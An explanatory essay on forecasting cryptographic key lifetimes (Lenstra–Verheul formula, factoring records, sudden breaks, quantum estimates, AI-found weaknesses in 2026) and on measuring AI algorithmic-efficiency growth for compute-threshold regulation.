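Schedules for retiring keys depend on forecasts of what attackers will be able to do years later. For RSA, the most fully documented forecast has erred on the safe side, because public attacks improved more slowly than it predicted. Forecasts of cryptographic strength have done badly when mathematicians found a new kind of attack, which could eliminate decades of planned safety margin at once.

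### Lenstra and Verheul's formula

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) tried to replace recommendations based on unstated judgement with a formula that anyone could check and adjust. They wanted cautious minimum key lengths for the following 20 to 30 years, so when unsure, they assumed attacks were easier than they probably were.

Their baseline is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American cipher with 56-bit keys. DES appeared in 1977 with a review due every five years, so they assumed that it was secure enough for business use until 1982. They put the work of breaking it at 500,000 Mips Years. A Mips Year is the amount of computing that a VAX 11/780, an early minicomputer, does in a year, and they counted a year on a 450 MHz Pentium II PC as 450 of them. The other assumptions are rates of growth:

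| Quantity | Default assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | Doubles every 18 months | A common reading of Moore's law |
| Attackers' budgets | Double every 10 years | Growth of US national product, 1975 to 1995 |
| Cost of attacking an RSA key | Halves every 18 months through better algorithms | 25 years of progress in factoring |
| Cost of attacking an elliptic-curve key | No fall through better algorithms | Almost no progress on well-chosen curves since 1978 |

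The first two rates determine how much work is out of an attacker's reach in year y:

W(y) = 500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) Mips Years

For 2020, 38 years after the baseline, cheaper computing multiplies W by 4.2 × 10^7 and bigger budgets multiply it by 14, which brings it to 2.9 × 10^14 Mips Years. Each doubling of W adds one bit to a symmetric cipher's key, so the 2020 minimum is 56 + 25.3 + 3.8 = 85.1 bits, which rounds up to 86.

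RSA needs another step, because its strength depends on the number field sieve. For a key of k bits, n is about 2^k and the sieve's running time is roughly proportional to

T(k) = exp[1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)]

Researchers had factored a 512-bit number in 1999 for less than 10,000 Mips Years. A key is long enough for year y if

T(k) / T(512) ≥ W(y) × 2^((y − 1999)/1.5) / 10,000

The extra power of 2 is the allowance for better algorithms. Over the 21 years to 2020 it grows to a factor of 2^14, or 16,384. With it included, the key must be 4.8 × 10^14 times harder to factor than a 512-bit one, which requires at least 1,881 bits. Without it, about 1,380 bits would be enough, so the allowance adds roughly 500 bits to the recommended length.

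If the computation needed for an attack halves every 18 months, efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. In the formula, cryptanalysis, the search for more efficient attacks, improves at a steady exponential rate, just as training methods do in forecasts of AI efficiency. Lenstra and Verheul had grounds for this assumption, listing 15 separate improvements in factoring and related calculations since the early 1970s, which together had saved about as much work as faster hardware had.

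They also recalculated their recommendations from two older factorisations and reported no significant change. The 1994 record, a 429-bit number, fits well. Working backwards from 1999, the formula estimates that factoring it took about 3,400 Mips Years. The reported figure was 5,000, which they considered too high. The fit is poorer for a 333-bit number from 1988, where the formula is off by a factor of about 20. But starting from that record would raise the 2020 recommendation only to about 2,060 bits, because the difficulty of factoring rises so steeply with key length.

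For elliptic curves, the user could replace the default with the assumption that attacks would improve as fast as those on RSA, which raised the 2020 minimum key size from 161 to 188 bits. Lenstra and Verheul offered this option despite their "fear or conviction" that any new insight might be fatal to elliptic curves. Lenstra later published a simpler version of their method with fewer settings. Giry and Bulens (2020) turned it into an online calculator in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*.

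### Twenty-seven years of factoring records

Researchers measure progress against RSA by factoring published challenge numbers. Nadia Heninger, who helped factor RSA-250, explains in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that cryptographers need regular records to keep their key-length recommendations up to date. The table compares the year each number was factored with the last year for which Lenstra and Verheul's formula would have accepted a key of the same length.

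| Challenge number | Length | Acceptable until | Publicly factored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 | 512 bits | 1986 | August 1999 | 13 years |
| RSA-768 | 768 bits | 1994 | December 2009 | 15 years |
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | 1995 | December 2019 | 24 years |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | 1996 | February 2020 | 24 years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 1997 | September 2026 | 29 years |

Eric Lu set the newest record by factoring RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). The mathematics blog post *New RSA number factored* puts a key of that length at about 74 bits of security, compared with 112 bits for RSA-2048.

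If the algorithms and the computing power used for the records had both improved at the assumed rates since 1999, the record would have reached about 1,230 bits in 2020 and 1,510 in 2026. It fell short partly because academic teams never had budgets as large as the formula assumes. But factoring algorithms also improved more slowly than expected. In 1999, factoring RSA-155 took the equivalent of at most 20 years on a single PC. By the running-time formula, RSA-250 is about 37,000 times harder, so the 1999 methods would have needed roughly 750,000 PC-years. The team that factored it in 2020 used about 2,700 core-years, 280 times less. Even if better algorithms account for that entire reduction, the computation needed halved every 31 months instead of every 18. The true rate was slower still, because a server core from 2020 is several times faster than a Pentium II.

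Public records can't show what intelligence agencies can do. Lenstra and Verheul thought it safe to assume that secret work was many years ahead. They report that the cryptographer Michael Wiener presented a 1993 design for a million-dollar machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours, and that someone then offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the cost. Their forecasts were therefore deliberately cautious, which explains some of the gap in the table. It does not explain why the gap has more than doubled, unless secret work has pulled much further ahead since 1999.

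### Breaks that no trend predicted

Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a system far weaker than expected. One of their examples was a new attack in the 1980s that suddenly broke a popular family of systems based on the knapsack problem. They could not predict when such events would happen, so they left them out of the formula.

The formula adds about 0.77 bits a year to a symmetric key (two-thirds of a bit for cheaper computing and a tenth for bigger budgets). Dividing a sudden loss of strength, in bits, by this rate gives the years of planned margin lost.

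| System | Advance | Strength before | Strength after | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 hash function | 2004 | 64 bits | 39 bits | 33 years |
| SHA-1 hash function | 2005 | 80 bits | 69 bits | 14 years |
| A binary-field pairing curve | 2013–14 | 128 bits | 59 bits | 90 years |
| 256-bit Barreto–Naehrig curves | 2016 | 128 bits | about 100 bits | about 37 years |
| SIKE, smallest version | 2022 | 128 bits | an hour on one processor core | All of it |

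MD5 and SHA-1 produce fingerprints of 128 and 160 bits. An attacker who finds a collision (two documents with the same fingerprint) can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. Random trial finds a collision after about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit fingerprint, so MD5 and SHA-1 started with strengths of 64 and 80 bits. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented MD5 collisions that took about 2^39 steps, and the next year Wang, Yin and Yu reduced the work for SHA-1 to 2^69 steps. By Lenstra and Verheul's formula, a 160-bit hash would have been adequate until 2013, but a strength of 69 bits was adequate only until 1998. Later work brought MD5 below 2^20 steps, which a PC can do in a moment. Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first actual SHA-1 collision in 2017, using about 2^63 steps.

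Lenstra and Verheul had assumed that users would drop any hash function that turned out to be weak, but users were slow to do so. In December 2008, more than four years after the first MD5 collisions, a team that included Lenstra used the flaw to forge a certificate that could have let them impersonate any secure website.

The advances of 2013 concerned discrete logarithms. An attacker knows g and the result of raising g to a secret power m inside a finite number system, and has to find m. Antoine Joux and others discovered that when the number system is built on a small prime such as 2, the problem is far easier than cryptographers had believed. Some designers had used such systems for pairings, an operation on elliptic curves that allows certain compact signatures and encryption schemes. In 2014, Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel calculated that one curve rated at 128 bits of security had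 only about 59, and they broke another with the same rating. These attacks do not affect ordinary Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which uses large primes.

Pairing designers who had chosen large primes also had a setback in 2016, when Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu found a faster version of the number field sieve for the fields their curves use. Later estimates put the security of the popular 256-bit Barreto–Naehrig curves at around 100 bits. An attack requiring 2^100 steps is still impossible in practice, so designers had time to respond.

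SIKE was a post-quantum method of agreeing on keys, based on maps between elliptic curves. In July 2022 NIST chose it for further study as a possible standard. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the key of the smallest version in about an hour. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997. Earlier attacks on SIKE had given no sign that its strength would decline.

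### The shrinking quantum computer

Lenstra and Verheul also left out quantum computers, since nobody knew whether large ones were feasible. Researchers have since repeatedly estimated how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA-2048 with Shor's algorithm. They usually measure size in physical qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer. It takes many physical qubits to make one reliable "logical" qubit.

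An influential 2012 estimate was that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, reduced this to 20 million by combining improvements from several earlier papers. They assumed that about one operation in a thousand fails and that each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the figure by a further factor of 20. In February 2026 Iceberg Quantum, an Australian start-up, published a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, although its error-correcting code needs links between distant qubits.

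From 2012 to 2025 the estimated number of qubits required fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, close to the rate that Lenstra and Verheul had assumed for ordinary attacks on RSA. With so few estimates, this could be a coincidence. The estimates also aren't equivalent, because Gidney's smaller machine needs most of a week instead of eight hours. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time has therefore hardly changed since 2019. Using fewer qubits for longer still helps an attacker, because building enough good qubits is the main obstacle.

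The falling requirement matters a lot for planning. Suppose the best machine has 1,000 sufficiently reliable qubits and the number doubles every year. The machine would reach a fixed target of 20 million in about 14 years. If the target also falls by a factor of 1.7 each year, the machine would reach it in about eight, and a planner who tracked only the hardware would schedule the change about six years too late.

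### Attacks found with AI in 2026

Lenstra and Verheul assumed that cryptanalysis would keep advancing at roughly the pace it had between 1970 and 1999. AI has put that assumption in doubt. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was against HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for further post-quantum signature schemes. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) reports that this attack lowers the estimated strength of HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108, and speculatively to as little as 81. The drop to 108 bits alone equals 26 years of planned margin. The attack recovers a key for HAWK-256, a small version published as a challenge, in under four hours on a 96-core server.

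The second attack makes an existing method 200 to 800 times faster against a version of AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven, but it remains impractical. Aumasson, a cryptographer, thinks the model's failure to find anything against full AES may be more significant. Neither result changed a schedule. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported that no product was using HAWK and that it was still a NIST candidate the day after the announcement.

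AI agents have also found weaknesses in more obscure designs. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had agents propose and test attacks on their own before a researcher reviewed the results. Eight published constructions failed to deliver what their designers had claimed. The failures came from mistakes in how the designers had built on hard mathematical problems, which were not themselves broken, and schedules of key lengths don't cover such mistakes.

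At the end of November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. One describes a new quantum attack on those standards, but *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack is far from practical. The other three papers support the security of lattice systems.

The discoveries behind the US security agencies' warning of 2 December changed schedules. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that unreleased models at both companies had made the discoveries, and that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve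 encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic reportedly found it in October, and OpenAI reportedly reproduced most of the finding in November.

Browser makers and network companies responded faster than any standards body could. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, says that from 15 March 2027 Google intends Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites) that sign with keys on P-256, the most common 256-bit elliptic curve. This gave the authorities 102 days' notice. NIST's October timetable would have allowed such keys until the end of 2035, and they would have been acceptable until 2044 under Lenstra and Verheul's formula, even with its cautious setting for elliptic curves.

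Google cites increased urgency but doesn't mention the AI findings, so the connection is likely but unconfirmed. It advises websites to choose certificate authorities that follow an older set of NSA rules, which permits longer conventional keys, such as 384-bit curves. This suggests Google expects longer keys to remain secure at least until post-quantum certificates are ready. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum protection in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

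Outsiders can't calculate whether these dates are right, because nobody has published a strength figure for the December findings, or even said whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. After the attacks on SHA-1, anyone could put its new strength into a formula and calculate how long it would last. Otto reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, which is a reason to hurry but not enough to set a date.

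### When a longer key is enough

A schedule can accommodate an advance if attacks still become much harder as keys grow. If factoring suddenly took a thousandth of the computation, RSA-2048 would lose 10 bits of strength, and a key of about 2,500 bits would restore them. The 2016 advance against pairing curves was larger and came without warning. Designers could still get back to 128 bits of strength by using curves of about 460 bits, but they had to update their systems early because no timetable included a loss of 28 bits in one year.

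By Gidney's estimates, a longer key helps little against Shor's algorithm. Doubling an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits raises the number of logical qubits needed from 1,399 to 2,692 and multiplies the number of basic operations by six. Against an ordinary computer, the same doubling multiplies the work by about a trillion. Larger versions of SIKE also added little protection. The largest, which its designers meant to be as strong as AES-256, took about 21 hours to break, compared with about one hour for the smallest. When the work an attack requires grows this slowly with key length, users have to replace the algorithm, and the only scheduling question is how quickly they can do it.

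How painful that is mainly depends on whether a replacement already exists. SHA-256 was available four years before Wang's attack on SHA-1, and another twelve years passed before anyone produced a collision, so careful users had time to switch. Users of elliptic curves are in a similar position because NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. If the December findings had come three years earlier, browser makers would have had no finished standard to switch to.

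## How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving, and how is it measured?

Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better algorithms would divide the work of attacking an RSA key by about 1.6 each year, but public factoring records later showed that the true rate was lower. Estimates for AI training are higher and far less certain. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 for the efficiency factor g, the number by which the compute needed for a given ability is divided each year. Over three years, that compute would fall 27-fold at a g of 3 and 216,000-fold at a g of 60. At the higher rate, an ability that first took 10^25 operations would take 4.6 × 10^19, which a single A100 chip could perform in about two days at its rated speed.

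Much of this spread arises because researchers use one name for different measurements. Every study fixes a level of performance and estimates how much the compute needed to reach it falls over time. The studies differ in how they define performance, whose models they include and how large those models are.

### The first estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown looked for later models that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with less training. They found that efficiency doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, according to *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), which makes g about 1.7. A broader study of image classifiers by Erdil and Besiroglu in 2022 found that the required compute halved every nine months (g = 2.5). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's 95% interval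 as 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a g between 1.4 and 8.

The figure of 3 that most policy papers use comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all on the same two collections of text, and fitted a scaling law that includes time. In simplified form it is

L = L₀ + a × (C × g^t)^(−b)

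where t is the number of years since a base year, so C × g^t is effective compute. The best fit had the required compute halving about every 8 months, which makes g about 2.8. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written for governments, still cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. But Epoch AI, where Ho works, gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 for the same study after updating the data.

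The developers with the most compute often have the best methods too, but the formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The fit can therefore attribute gains from compute to better methods, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which Ho called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But when Whitfill and two colleagues made their own estimate in 2025, they also got 3, with an interval from 2 to 40.

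### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had found between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, and tried to find out which inventions produced it. They used ablation, which meant swapping one component of a small modern model for its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

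Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, which still left a gap of about 290-fold.

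Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all large language models now use, replaced them. The error of a Transformer falls faster as compute grows, so the two scaling laws have different exponents. Suppose the reducible part of the error is proportional to C^(−b₁) for the old design and C^(−b₂) for the new one. A run of C operations with the old design then matches a run of C / f(C) with the new one, where

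f(C) ∝ C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

If the exponents are equal, the new design cuts compute by the same factor at every size. If b₁ is 0.06 and b₂ is 0.09, the saving grows with the cube root of C, so an 8-fold saving at 10^16 operations becomes an 80-fold saving at 10^19. In the actual experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

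Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the gain from switching to Transformers is a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training data, contributes a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together contribute 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of about 3,360 over 11 years, or a g of 2.1. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20, which would make g only 1.3.

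The extrapolation is very long, since none of the models had more than 29 million parameters and Epoch AI describes the LSTM runs as using under 10^17 operations. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data. But they identified a problem with using a single g, because its value depends on the starting point. For example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers with an unchanging design gets 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs of the same size, but it is always exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so g is 1 in that comparison.

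Practically every model near a compute threshold is already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't reduce the compute needed to match it. A legislator who takes g = 3 from the 2012–2023 data is therefore partly counting a gain that developers have already made. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have yielded less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, disagrees with Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the rate at a factor of about 4 a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes some gains from better hardware.

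### Small experiments with a public record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed. According to a note by METR (2026), 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a new record of 81.2 seconds (1.35 minutes).

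A 31-fold gain in 22 months would make g about 6.5, but the speedrun started from an old training recipe. METR sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from published work gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0, and ideas invented for the speedrun gave 1.6. Much of the speed-up therefore came from entrants applying in a few months what the field had learned over several years. Counting only the invented ideas makes g about 1.3.

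In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach spreads the gain over the period since GPT-2 in 2019 and gets a g of 1.6. He also finds that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, with better use of the chips adding only about 10%. The speedrun is therefore a reasonable guide to savings in operations, the quantity used in the laws. But it holds the training data fixed, and when Gundlach adds a rough allowance for better data, g rises to about 2.2.

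Some speedrun tricks probably work only on tiny models, but others have already been used in much larger ones. For example, an entrant invented Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters, for the third record, and it was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the contribution of data directly. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data. They couldn't compare losses across datasets, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. For models trained with 10^19 operations, six years of better data raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes raised it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying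 them gives a total factor of about 44, or a g of 1.9 per year.

Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in the training data takes up room it needs, while a large one can absorb nearly everything. They also think the main value of better recipes is that they make it possible to train very large models at all. Their experiment doesn't measure this benefit, because a run of 10^19 operations is a millionth the size of one at the European threshold.

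The cost of reproducing GPT-2 provides a third check. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), says that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019 and that he can now train a better model for about $73. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year, but part of the fall comes from cheaper chips. Byrnes suggests that, roughly, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better use of hardware 2.5, learning algorithms 5 and data 8. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they make g about 1.7. The three small-scale checks agree fairly well, but they all leave out post-training.

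### Joining many tests on one scale

Any single test is useful for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones score close to full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. Models that were never run on the same test can be compared if a chain of other models and tests connects them.

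They then assumed that ability depends on training compute as

ability = k × ln(C) + q

where q stands for the quality of a developer's methods. The slope k has to come from models that differ only in size, and only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so

g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama families give a g of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the intervals run from 1 to 50. The most important number in the central estimate comes from just 12 models. The method also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every size, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

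### Catching up

Aaron Scher of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, distinguishes between two rates. *Frontier progress* is how much the best models improve through better methods, apart from their growing compute. Measuring it requires guessing, for example, how good a model from 2020 would have been with the compute of 2025. *Catch-up progress* is how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. Researchers can measure it directly from models' release dates, scores and training compute.

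Scher took 13 ability levels on an index that averages ten tests. For each level, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one and drew a line through them. The median slope gives a g of 16, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels gives 57, which he rounds to 60. His final estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

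The slopes vary enormously. For one level, six models released within seven months imply a g of about 30,000. The first was xAI's Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, according to outside estimates. That difference is too large to reflect a week of improvement in training methods. A commenter on LessWrong objected that wasteful models like Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 were driving the result. Scher removed both and still got 16 for the median and 44 for the weighted average. The commenter withdrew that point but still thought the method unreliable, while agreeing that 3 was too low for catch-up.

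Score levels with a longer record give less extreme estimates. GPT-4 passed a score of 20 in March 2023, and over the next 28 months seven more models reached that score, each with less compute than the one before. According to the fitted line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 8.6 a year, or about 150 over the 28 months.

Scher also compared two models from the same developer, Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat the older model with about a tenth of the training compute. This comparison alone would make g about 40. But the newer model is a reasoning model and costs more to use, which offsets part of the saving in training.

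Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show how much estimates from one dataset depend on which models are included. They analysed 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Improvements shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, which makes g about 3.5. The least compute a major developer used to reach a low score of 15% fell 50-fold, for a g of about 6. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, which is a g of at least 36 even when spread over the full 30 months of data.

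### Why the figures differ

The table puts the main results side by side. Several of the yearly factors are conversions from totals or halving times.

| Source | What is held fixed | Period | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining loss, extrapolated to 10^22 operations | 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
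| NanoGPT speedrun | Loss of a 124-million-parameter model | 2019–2026 | 1.6; 2.2 with better data |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy tests, at 10^19 operations | 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score | 2023–2024 | 3.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 tests | up to 2025 | 6 |
| Mertens and colleagues, least compute | Low MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | 6 for major developers; at least 36 for all |
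| MIRI | Average score on ten tests, least compute | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

Estimates based on loss are all below 3x a year, and most of those based on test scores are higher. Developers have increasingly chosen data and training methods that improve useful skills, even when these do little to help models predict ordinary text. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, a May 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, guessed that overall progress was about 4.5x a year, while progress on loss alone had dropped somewhat below 3x. Patel and Han's result is low for a study based on test scores, probably because their models were small and had no post-training.

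Post-training also explains why studies of short, recent periods give higher figures. Epoch AI puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on hard science and mathematics questions. A single tenfold gain multiplies g by 3.2 in a study covering two years, but by only 1.2 in one covering eleven. Estimates for 2023–2025 are too high as a guide to the long run if reasoning was a one-off step, while those for 2012–2023 are too low if developers find something comparable every few years.

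Some of the measured gain in efficiency comes from shifting work from training to use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute for running a model by a factor of ten if they use 10 to 100 times more to train it. Reasoning models do the opposite, using more compute when they run to save on training. Falling prices for AI services are a poor guide to algorithmic efficiency for the same reason. The price of a fixed ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but that also reflects cheaper chips, competition between companies, and small models that learned from bigger ones. After adjusting open models' prices for cheaper hardware, researchers get a factor of about 3.2 a year, but this still measures the cost of running models, which the compute laws do not count.

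Test scores can also rise without any gain in ability. Test questions leak into the training data over time, and developers tune their models for popular tests. Both make newer models look better for their compute, which raises g. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks the effect is real but modest, because new models also do better on tasks that nobody tuned them for. The problem can arise even with honest data selection. Gundlach suggests that models trained on one filtered dataset may do well on a popular test of everyday reasoning mainly because the dataset's text resembles the test.

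Distortions from secret methods are harder to correct. Mertens and colleagues find that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, and that a single company's models can differ by a factor of more than 40. Microsoft, the most efficient developer in their data, is well known for training its Phi models on synthetic data. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from parameters and tokens alone, so their estimates omit the compute used to generate that data and make the models look more efficient than they are.

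Public estimates may never include the leading companies' best methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that when METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A public estimate of the minimum compute an ability requires is therefore only an upper limit, because someone may already be achieving it with less in private.

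Epoch AI's essay reviews most of this evidence and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, for all training including post-training. That seems a fair reading. But Ho says the number might change from one day to the next, and a law could hardly use it without a margin for error.

### Estimates built on guessed compute

The benchmark studies need a training compute figure for every model, and for closed models that figure is usually an outsider's guess. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and McCandlish has remarked that people tend to overestimate the company's compute. Both statements suggest that some of these guesses are too high. The effect on g depends on which guesses are wrong.

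If every compute estimate is four times too high, g stays the same, because it depends only on ratios. If outsiders have overestimated compute more for newer leading models than for older ones, frontier progress has been faster than the studies show. In the formula that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, a fourfold overestimate of a model's compute lowers q by 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23, which is more than nine months of measured progress.

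Catch-up estimates can instead be too high. Suppose outsiders think a closed model took 3 × 10^26 operations when it really took 7.5 × 10^25, and a year later an open model with published figures matches it using 10^25. Then g appears to be 30 when it is really 7.5. Scher reduced this risk by using only models whose compute Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely". That rule excluded OpenAI's o1, which was probably the first model to reach Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute, so leaving it out makes the slope too steep.

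The disclosure is too vague to use for correcting the estimates, and it covers models released in 2026, while most of the studies stop in 2025. It mainly weakens confidence in any estimate of frontier progress that relies on closed models.

### The rate a regulator needs

A rule meant to hold ability constant has to cover every model that reaches a given level of ability, however little compute it took. Its threshold should therefore follow the least compute any developer has used to reach that level, which is what catch-up studies measure. Suppose frontier progress is a factor of 3 a year and catch-up progress is a factor of 10, and a regulator lowers a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the frontier rate. After two years the threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but a developer needs only 10^23 FLOP to match a model that took 10^25 at the start.

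In 2025, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training run. Regulators would be mistaken to do the same, because a model that learned a dangerous skill from a stronger model is as dangerous as one that learned it from scratch. Distillation makes catch-up progress depend on the frontier, since a copy that needs less compute can appear only after someone has trained the original. Catch-up progress can still be much faster than frontier progress as long as the leading developers keep producing better models to copy.

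The rate also depends on which ability is tested. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a test of hard mathematics, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, which raises g from 3.5 to 4.4. None of the studies here measures catch-up on tests of hacking or help with biological weapons, the abilities that worry legislators most. Until someone does, a regulator could use a general figure of about 10, but would have to assume that the compute needed for dangerous skills falls at the same rate as the compute needed for a given exam score.

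Following the least compute lets one wrong entry set the whole trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a g of 200 because the database held faulty compute figures for a couple of small models. A regulator can demand accurate figures from the developers it covers, but the models that determine the catch-up rate are mostly below the threshold. Their developers have no duty to report anything, so the regulator would have to rely on whatever they choose to publish.

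## How can future efficiency gains be forecast?

A regulator who sets next year's threshold today has to forecast g for that year. Even a perfect measurement of the past rate would help only if that rate continued. Forecasters have four main methods, and each needs different data.

| Method | Data it needs | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating a past rate | Training compute and scores for many models over several years | A break in the trend, or a rate taken from the wrong ability |
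| Modelling research as production | Number of researchers, compute used for experiments, past progress | Ideas getting harder to find, or labour replacing compute less easily than assumed |
| Asking experts | Precise questions and a record of earlier answers | Shared blind spots, no access to unpublished results |
| Indicators from inside laboratories | Losses, internal test scores, staff surveys | Selective disclosure, or an indicator that moves when ability does not |

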